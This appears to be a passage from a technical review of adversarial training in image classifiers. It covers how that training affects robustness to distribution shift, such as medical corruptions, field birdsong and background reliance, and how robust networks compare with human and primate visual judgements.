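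They tested all three on ordinary images and on MedMNIST-C, which adds noise, blur, contrast changes, JPEG compression and other corruptions. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class.

| Task | Standard: ordinary | Adversarial: ordinary | Standard: corrupted | Adversarial: corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue slides) | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
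| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

On OctMNIST, which has four classes, corruption reduced the standard network's accuracy almost to chance. The adversarially trained network was 10 points less accurate than the standard one on ordinary images but 33 points more accurate on corrupted ones. Across the five tasks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 points and raised accuracy on corrupted images for every task except PneumoniaMNIST, which contains chest X-rays.

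The networks trained on perturbed images scored 59.24% on ordinary PathMNIST images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. Some of this accuracy may come from robust features, because random labels let them leak into the training set, as Goh showed on CIFAR-10. When the test images were corrupted, these networks mostly lost accuracy as sharply as the standard ones. The PneumoniaMNIST network still did well, however, so a feature that an attacker can easily reverse may survive blur or noise.

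Mouton and colleagues conclude that non-robust features help on ordinary data and do harm under distribution shift. The claim about shift is less secure, because all the shifts were artificial and many of them change fine detail, as small perturbations do. None of the networks trained on blurred or noisy images, and the researchers acknowledge that such augmentation might narrow the gap. If ordinary augmentation gave the same 33-point gain on OctMNIST, there would be little reason to give up 10 points on clean images. The study also used only one small convolutional architecture on images of 32 × 32 pixels.

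### Birdsong recorded in the field

In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) tested a natural shift. They trained networks on recordings that each focus on one bird, then tested the networks on recordings from fixed microphones in the field, where several species may call at once over wind and other noise. The networks received each recording as a spectrogram, an image of the sound's energy at each frequency over time, and the adversarial attacks changed the spectrogram.

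The score was mean average precision, which is 1 if the network ranks every recording that contains a species above every recording that doesn't, for all species. Adversarial training raised the average score over seven test sets from 0.38 to 0.41 for a ConvNeXt and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet, which classifies a sound by comparing it with learned examples. On the noisiest set, AudioProtoPNet improved from 0.25 to 0.32. On the set where the standard networks scored 0.68, the gain was at most 0.01, and on one set the ConvNeXt lost 0.01.

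These networks did not become robust in the usual sense. They trained with a budget of 0.1, but a ten-step PGD attack with half that budget eliminated almost all their performance. Even at 0.01, AudioProtoPNet scored only 0.15 on a scale where 1 means the attack did no damage. Heinrich and colleagues trained with one-step attacks to save time. Mądry and colleagues had already found that such training can leave a network with no robustness to PGD. The better scores in the field therefore can't come from resistance to worst-case changes of size 0.1. The perturbations more likely worked as a demanding form of data augmentation.

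The adversarial method perturbed the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. Perturbing the weights can improve generalisation by itself, so some of the total gain over standard training may have come from that. A version that kept the weight perturbations but aimed its input attacks at the network's representation instead of its answers gained less, with averages of 0.39 and 0.41, so the kind of input perturbation also matters.

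Heinrich and colleagues also report that larger shifts tended to bring larger gains. The rank correlation was 0.43 for the main method and 0.75 for the other version. With only seven test sets, even 0.75 could easily be due to chance.

### More reliance on backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They began with a regression problem in which the correct answer Y depends only on core features, while the spurious features are correlated with the core ones. For a linear model with weights θ, the worst squared error under attack is

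$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q\big)^2,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

The attacker adds ε‖θ‖_q to the absolute error. ‖θ‖_q is the Euclidean length of the weight vector under an ℓ2 attack and the sum of the weights' absolute values under an ℓ∞ attack.

If a spurious feature nearly always has the same value as a core feature, a model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or ½ on each, and its predictions hardly change. Splitting the weight reduces the Euclidean length of the weight vector from 1 to 0.71, so an ℓ2 attacker does less damage and adversarial training favours the split. The weights sum to 1 either way, so training against an ℓ∞ attacker doesn't favour using the spurious feature. But if the spurious feature is three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on it alone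 gives nearly the same predictions and the ℓ∞ attacker does only a third of the damage, so adversarial training favours the spurious feature.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same conditions by solving the problem numerically with two core and three spurious features. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget increased reliance on the spurious features whatever their scale, but training with an ℓ∞ budget did so only when the spurious features were larger than the core features. When the researchers disrupted the correlation between core and spurious features, models that used both got worse faster than models that used only core features.

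They next tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, half with ℓ2 budgets and half with ℓ∞ budgets, against standard networks of the same two architectures. Two of the tests changed the backgrounds of images. ImageNet-9 pastes objects onto backgrounds taken either from the same class or at random, and the difference in accuracy between same-class and random backgrounds measures how much a network relies on the background. On Waterbirds, they froze each network, trained only a new last layer, and compared its accuracy for birds on their usual backgrounds with its accuracy for birds on the wrong ones.

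| Test | ℓ2 networks with a larger gap than the standard network | ℓ∞ networks with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

When the backgrounds in ImageNet-9 were randomized, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while a standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7%. The evidence that adversarial training makes models less robust to background changes is strong for ℓ2 training but almost evenly split for ℓ∞ training.

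A test that added noise to either the object or its surroundings gave similar results. With larger ℓ2 budgets, networks became less sensitive to the object relative to the background. With ℓ∞ budgets, this happened on a task with ten broad classes but not on ImageNet's full thousand classes. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that backgrounds differ less among a thousand classes, so a smaller perturbation is enough to make one background resemble another. They did not measure the strength of those background features, so their explanation is a conjecture.

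Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks kept about the same share of their ImageNet accuracy on ImageNet-C as standard networks did, but a smaller share on ObjectNet. They attribute the difference to ObjectNet's unfamiliar backgrounds, but ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects. Less accurate networks also often keep a smaller share of their accuracy under shift. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2, a network with 80% ImageNet accuracy keeps 86% of it, while one with 60% keeps 77%. So comparing shares doesn't fully correct for the robust networks' lower starting accuracy.

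The ImageNet-C result also conflicts with the medical study. If robust networks have lower accuracy on clean images and keep the same share of it under corruption as standard networks do, they do worse on corrupted images. On OctMNIST, however, adversarial training more than doubled accuracy under corruption. Backgrounds can't explain the difference, because the corruptions leave them in place. The standard networks in the medical study may have been unusually fragile.

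### What a budget removes

The two bodies of evidence are compatible if adversarial training selects features by their strength, with no regard to whether they are core or spurious. Suppose a core feature has an average value of 0.3 in the direction of the correct label and a spurious feature has an average of 1.0. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can reduce each by 0.2:

$$0.3-0.2=0.1,\qquad\qquad 1.0-0.2=0.8.$$

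The core feature's share of the total falls from 23% to 11%. If the strengths are reversed, the same budget raises the core feature's share from 77% to 89%. A budget of 0.3 or more eliminates the weaker feature entirely.

If the two features have independent Gaussian noise of equal size, these remaining strengths are also the relative weights in the most robust linear classifier. The table gives its accuracy when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. In the shifted data, the spurious feature points to the wrong class.

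| Core strength | Spurious strength | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | Standard | 85.2% | 19.2% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | Robust | 84.8% | 17.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | Standard | 85.2% | 80.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | Robust | 84.8% | 83.0% |

Ordinary accuracy is the same in both cases, so a researcher could not use it to predict whether robust training would help or harm. On Waterbirds, a blue sea behind the bird is a strong signal, while the details that separate one kind of bird from another may be faint. In the medical images, blur and noise may destroy the faint features, while the outline of an organ may survive both the attack and the corruption. Neither study measured how strong these features were, so the results fit this explanation but don't confirm it.

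This explanation also applies only to ℓ∞ budgets. With equal noise, an ℓ2 attacker would not change the ratio of the two weights. The stronger effect of ℓ2 training on backgrounds must therefore have the other explanation, that the model spreads its weight over correlated features.

Another experiment by Moayeri and colleagues shows that a spurious feature can be robust. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with a slight red tint in five of the classes and a slight green tint in the other five, with some exceptions. When the test images had the same tints, networks trained with more reliable tints were more accurate under attack. This gain in accuracy was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. High robust accuracy on data like the training data is therefore not evidence that a network has stopped relying on spurious features.

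### When training on attacked data helps

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when training on attacked data helps under distribution shift, using a classification problem with Gaussian features. The core feature always matches the label, and the spurious one matches it in a share ζ of the training data. They fitted a linear classifier, attacked the training data once, and fitted a second classifier to the attacked data. They compared the two classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious feature matched the label only half the time.

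The results depend on ζ and on how well each feature separates the classes. With an ℓ∞ attack and a moderately reliable spurious feature, the new classifier was better over a wide range of conditions. When the spurious feature was highly reliable, the new classifier was better if the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious feature, and could be worse if the spurious feature separated them more clearly. ℓ2 attacks produced no consistent improvement.

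A calculation with averages helps explain the ℓ∞ results. The attack moves both features against the label by ε. If the spurious feature has mean μ_s where it matches the label and −μ_s where it doesn't, the attack lowers its average support for the label from (2ζ − 1)μ_s to (2ζ − 1)μ_s − ε. In the table, ε is 0.1.

| Core mean | Spurious mean | Share matching, ζ | Core support | Average spurious support |
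|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 1 → 0.9 (−10%) | 0.2 → 0.1 (−50%) |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 2 → 1.9 (−5%) | 0.9 → 0.8 (−11%) |
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 1 → 0.9 (−10%) | 1.8 → 1.7 (−6%) |

In the first row, the exceptions have already cancelled most of the spurious feature's support, so the attack halves what is left. In the last row, the attack weakens the core feature proportionally more. The subtraction is the same as before, except that a feature's strength now also depends on how often it is correct.

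An ℓ2 attacker changes each feature in proportion to the classifier's weight on it. In the first row, the original classifier gives the core feature about ten times the weight of the spurious one, so the attack mostly changes the core feature. With the comparable ℓ2 budget of 0.14, core support drops by 14% and spurious support by 7%, which shifts the new classifier towards the spurious feature.

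Attacking the data once only approximates adversarial training. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the attack at every training step, but only for linear classifiers on artificial data with two features. Their main calculations describe the direction of small effects, because they used an attack budget of 0.01 with feature means between 0.5 and 3. Applying the conditions to Waterbirds would require measuring how well the birds and the backgrounds separate the classes, which Wang and colleagues say remains difficult for real data.

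### Different corruptions, different results

Whether robust training helps depends on the type of corruption as well as the features. *CTBENCH* (2024) compares standard and adversarial training with *certified training*, which optimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss instead of searching for an attack. Certified training improved accuracy under some corruptions and greatly reduced it under others. It helped on images reduced to their edges, while adversarial training did better on images with added stripes. Neither helped against changes in brightness, which can shift every pixel value by far more than the perturbation budget. The networks with the highest certified accuracy were not reliably the best under corruption.

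On ImageNet, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 models and found a trade-off between adversarial robustness and robustness to natural shifts among models with the same architecture. Pre-training on more data or without labels significantly improved robustness to natural shifts. The trade-off agrees better with the results of Moayeri and colleagues than with those of the medical study, but comparing whole models doesn't show which features they lost.

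### Attacks on shifted images

An attacker can also perturb an image that fog has already degraded. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 models this way, most of them adversarially trained. They attacked images with 15 kinds of corruption and images from re-collected and natural-shift test sets. They also tested the models on ordinary images with attacks not used in training, such as recolouring or slight warping. The table gives some of their results for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

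| Model | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy under shift | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy under shift | Accuracy under new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 with synthetic images | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% | 26.5% |
| One-step training, ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% |

Li and colleagues point out that the most robust models lose the most robustness under shift, and conclude that progress on ordinary images brings diminishing returns. The better model, listed first in the table, does lose more robust accuracy under shift than the last model (26 points versus 18), but it keeps a slightly larger share of its robust accuracy (63% versus 58%).

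For most of the data shifts, a straight line predicted robust accuracy on shifted images from robust accuracy on ordinary ones, with an R² above 0.9. For fog on ImageNet, a 10-point gain in robust accuracy on ordinary images came with a gain of only about one point on foggy ones. Extending the lines to a model with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary images gave an average robust accuracy under data shifts of only 66% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for ImageNet. These estimates hold only if the lines stay straight far beyond the best models tested, all of which date from 2023 or earlier.

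One training method, HAT, lost 46 points of robust accuracy when the images had Gaussian noise, while the average model lost 9. Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks carried over fairly well to larger ℓ∞ budgets and to ℓ2 attacks, but was almost unrelated to robustness against warping.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) applies the combined test to a pretrained vision transformer, comparing ways of fine-tuning it adversarially. Its method, SAFT, had the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD on every shifted test set. On shifted images without an attack, SAFT lost a smaller share of its accuracy than full adversarial training on three of five benchmarks. As with effective robustness, a smaller relative loss doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on the shifted images.

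### Methods designed for distribution shift

Training a model to handle distribution shift does not also make it adversarially robust. Zou and Liu (2023) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models* that existing methods for generalising to new distributions remain vulnerable to attack. Li and colleagues found the same for CARD-Deck, then the top method on RobustBench's leaderboard for common corruptions. Its accuracy under data shifts was 83.5%, higher than that of any model in the table above, but its robust accuracy was 1.0% on ordinary images and 0.5% on shifted ones.

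Combining the two aims has not been straightforward either. Li and colleagues tested a method that trains against several attacks and treats each one as a separate domain, so the network has to find features that work under all of them. Its robust accuracy was 43.3% on ordinary images and 26.2% under data shifts, compared with 49.4% and 30.2% for plain adversarial training with a similar network. Li and colleagues suggest treating different sources of data as the domains instead. This would target features that change from one source to another, which an attack on a single image may leave unchanged.

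## Comparisons with human judgement

A feature can survive every perturbation within a budget even if no person uses it. The gradients of robust networks look like objects, which suggests some overlap with human vision, but this resemblance is weak evidence. People can also recognize objects without texture or without an overall outline, so no single cue can represent the features they use. Researchers have therefore tested people directly, using images that change a network's answer and images that leave it unchanged.

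### Attacks made for standard networks

Perturbations that fool standard networks look like noise to people but can slightly bias their answers. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) perturbed photographs to fool ten networks at once, some of which blurred the image roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on a 255-point scale, enough for people to notice. Thirty-eight people saw each image for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They made more mistakes than when the same perturbation was flipped upside down. Flipping kept the perturbation's size but removed nearly all its effect on networks.

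Because a visible perturbation might hide part of the object, both answer choices were wrong in another condition. For example, people might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted class more often than chance. With no time limit, people generally recognised the original object.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, dropped the time limit and used perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. In one experiment, people saw two copies of a photograph, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and said which looked more like a cat. At 2/255, they picked the copy the attack favoured on 52% of trials. A network not used to make the images picked it on 85.3%.

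The 52% is reliably above chance, but it doesn't show that people use non-robust features. A small perturbation can also change a robust feature slightly, which is how robust features leaked into the random-label dataset that Goh studied. Someone comparing two nearly identical pictures might notice such a change. People tended to prefer perturbations with stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16.

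Forced choices can also exaggerate agreement between people and networks. Zhou and Firestone argued in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) that people can often tell how a network will label an image made to fool it. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement was weak and seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. When they controlled the choice of images and answer options, agreement fell nearly to chance. Veerabadran and colleagues guarded against some of these problems by asking two different questions about the same pair of images, and found that people's choices changed with the question.

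### Attacks made for robust networks

Perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network affect people's judgements far more than those computed on a standard network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) attacked a standard ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained ones, then showed people each image for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. At an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations from a network trained with a budget of 3 changed about 90% of people's answers. When the perturbations were designed to produce a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations from the standard network had almost no effect on people's answers.

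Random noise of the same size doesn't disrupt people's recognition of objects, so the direction of the perturbation must matter. The robust network evidently responds to some of the same visible features as people. The match is incomplete, because disrupting people as much as a second robust network took a perturbation about twice as large.

It is less clear whether these images fool people. Spread evenly, a budget of 30 would change each of the image's 150,528 values by about 20/255, ten times the change allowed in training. That may be enough to draw parts of another animal into the picture, and a person who then reports the new animal isn't making a mistake. Bartoldson and colleagues made a similar point about attacked CIFAR-10 images that no longer showed their original class.

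Biological neurons may not be especially stable either. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested neurons in the visual systems of primates with adversarial images and found them about as susceptible as robustly trained artificial networks. However, a brain combines the activity of many neurons, so its judgements could be more stable than any single neuron.

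### Images that a network treats as the same

Researchers can also look for image changes that don't affect a network and test whether people ignore them too. This is the opposite of an adversarial attack, which looks for changes that do affect the network. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from noise and adjusted it until the activity it produced at one stage of a network matched that produced by a photograph. The resulting images are called *model metamers*. Ilyas and colleagues had copied photographs through a robust network in much the same way. If the network is insensitive only to changes that people ignore, people should still recognise the object in its metamers.

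The two tests can give opposite results. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly stable under attack, but because it gives noise and photographs the same label, noise would count as a match for any photograph.

People chose among 16 categories. Their accuracy was close to chance on metamers from the last stages of standard networks, and many of these images looked like noise. People did little better on metamers from networks trained without labels, and training on repainted images, which reduces reliance on texture, didn't help. Adversarial training made the metamers clearly more recognisable, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Even so, people recognised late-stage metamers from robust networks less well than ordinary photographs.

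More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the rank correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant, though a sample this small can't rule out a moderate relationship. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet people recognised one version's metamers much more often. Across 26 networks, accuracy on ImageNet-C was also unrelated to how recognisable the metamers were.

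When people failed to recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually failed too. Feather and colleagues concluded that each network ignores some differences that matter to people and other networks, and that adversarial training makes networks respond to some of these differences.

### Steering neurons in monkeys

Recordings from monkeys give similar evidence without an object-naming task. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, recorded from face-selective areas of the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. A standard and a robust ResNet-50 predicted each recording site's responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. The team then used each network to alter photographs in 11 steps, aiming to raise or lower a site's firing by a predicted amount.

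| Network | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.855 | 0.711 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.470 | 0.308 |

The table gives the average correlation between the intended changes in firing and the actual ones. The robust network was much better at steering the neurons, although its predictions for ordinary photographs were no better. The averages cover only five sites per monkey, all in areas that respond to faces.

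*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* summarises later work by the same group, in which networks that steered neurons poorly tended to alter fine detail in the images. Some of these networks could still predict which images made with other networks would steer the neurons. A standard network may therefore represent the features that drive a neuron but also respond to fine patterns that the neuron ignores.

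*SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) also reports good control with an adversarially trained vision transformer, and describes the images from robust networks as more "shape-like". But Kim and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were no more sensitive to shape when it appeared alone, so the appearance of the altered images isn't enough to establish which cues the networks use.

### Images on which robust networks disagree

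Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, accept that robust networks and people share some sensitivities, and cite a newer preprint by Prince's group as further evidence. To test whether networks and people also divide images into the same categories, they searched for images that two robust networks label differently and asked people which label was right.

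They used four ImageNet classifiers trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255: ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L. For each image, they assigned class A to one network and class B to another, then adjusted the inputs of an image generator, BigGAN, to minimise

$$-\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x).$$

Here f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to their assigned classes. The loss is low only if the first network gives a high probability to A and the second to B. The search used no gradients, so uninformative gradients could not affect it.

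The 1,008 images comprised three for each combination of six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes. Sixty people judged 168 images each, choosing between the two classes and reporting how sure they were. Each image was judged by ten people. The table shows how often each predictor matched an individual's choice.

| Predictor | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Made to split it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
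| Majority of the other nine people | The same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Made with the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | All | 67.3% on average |
| One other person | All | 81.3% on average |

The first two rows seem to show that robust networks do no better than chance on images that people classify consistently. Agreement stayed near 50% even when all ten people gave the same answer, and for answers they called certain. When Reznik and colleagues also took confidence into account, they found weak agreement with people for the two convolutional networks and no significant agreement for the two transformers.

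### Why the average is 50%

The design guarantees an average of 50%. On each image, the two networks give opposite answers and the person has to choose one of them, so exactly one network agrees with the person. The two agreement rates for each pair therefore add up to 100%. Every network appears in three of the six pairs, with equal numbers of images, so the four overall rates must add up to about 200%:

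$$51.3+50.8+49.3+48.6=200.0.$$

If two networks agree with people equally often on two-choice images, each will agree with people on half of the images where the networks disagree, however high their overall agreement with people is. Suppose each agrees with people on 90% of images and they make their mistakes independently. They disagree with each other on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of images, and each agrees with people on half of those. If each agreed with people on only 60% of images, they would disagree with each other on 48%, and each would still agree with people on half of those. A search that keeps only the disagreements therefore can't distinguish these cases.

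Reznik and colleagues argue that their design did not force the result, and they are right about any single network. When they simulated people whose choices followed one network's preferences, with realistic variation between individuals, that network reached 85.5–87.9% agreement on its own images. The other three would have had to average about 38%.

With real people, however, the share of answers that matched either network in a pair stayed between 42.1% and 57.9%, and no pair differed significantly from an even split. So none of the four networks stands out as close to human judgement, but an even split can't show how far from it they are. The results for unanimous images and confident answers have the same limitation.

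### Seventeen other networks

The 17 other classifiers provide better evidence, because nobody used them to make or choose the images and their agreement with people could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%. All of them scored above chance, from 60.7% to 73.2%, but below the 85.9% achieved by the majority answer of the other nine people. Their average was 14 points below the agreement between two individuals, and exceeded the 50% expected by chance by a little over half as much as that agreement did.

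The networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so they don't share a single non-human way of dividing the images. More robust networks were not significantly closer to human judgements, though 17 networks are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

The size of the 14-point gap depends on how the images were chosen, so it shouldn't be read as the difference on ordinary photographs. At least two robust networks disagree on each image, and similar networks often share weaknesses. There was no equivalent search for images that people disagree on. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people might have comparable weaknesses, which are hard to find without access to a person's brain.

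The images also limit the result. BigGAN generated each one by mixing two classes, and some are ambiguous or hard to describe. They cover only eight classes: a bird, a frog, a dog, a lion and four kinds of vehicle. People who must call a strange green shape either "tailed frog" or "container ship" may all go by its colour, so their agreement doesn't prove that they recognised an object. Still, when participants said they were certain, their answers matched the majority choice of the other participants about 93% of the time. People had some consistent basis for these choices that the networks lacked or weighted differently.

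### Stable answers with different boundaries

None of this contradicts the evidence that robust networks and people share features. Suppose each image is described by a single number, real frog images score between 0 and 2, real ship images score between 8 and 10, and an attacker can change an image's number by at most 1. Any classifier that switches from "frog" to "ship" between 3 and 7 labels every real image correctly, even under attack.

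If people switch from "frog" to "ship" at a feature value of 5, network A at 3.5 and network B at 6.5, all three use the same feature and are equally robust. At 4, A outputs "ship" while B outputs "frog", which is also what people see. A search for disagreements between A and B finds only images between 3.5 and 6.5. People agree with B on those below 5 and with A on the rest, which is about half each.

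Adversarial training constrains a network's answers near the training images but does little to constrain them further away. A network can therefore be stable under small changes and still draw its category boundaries in different places from people, as the 17 networks do.

The study included no standard network, so it can't show whether adversarial training moves a network's boundaries closer to people's. Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that made that comparison with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 classes. When a standard and a robust network disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one.
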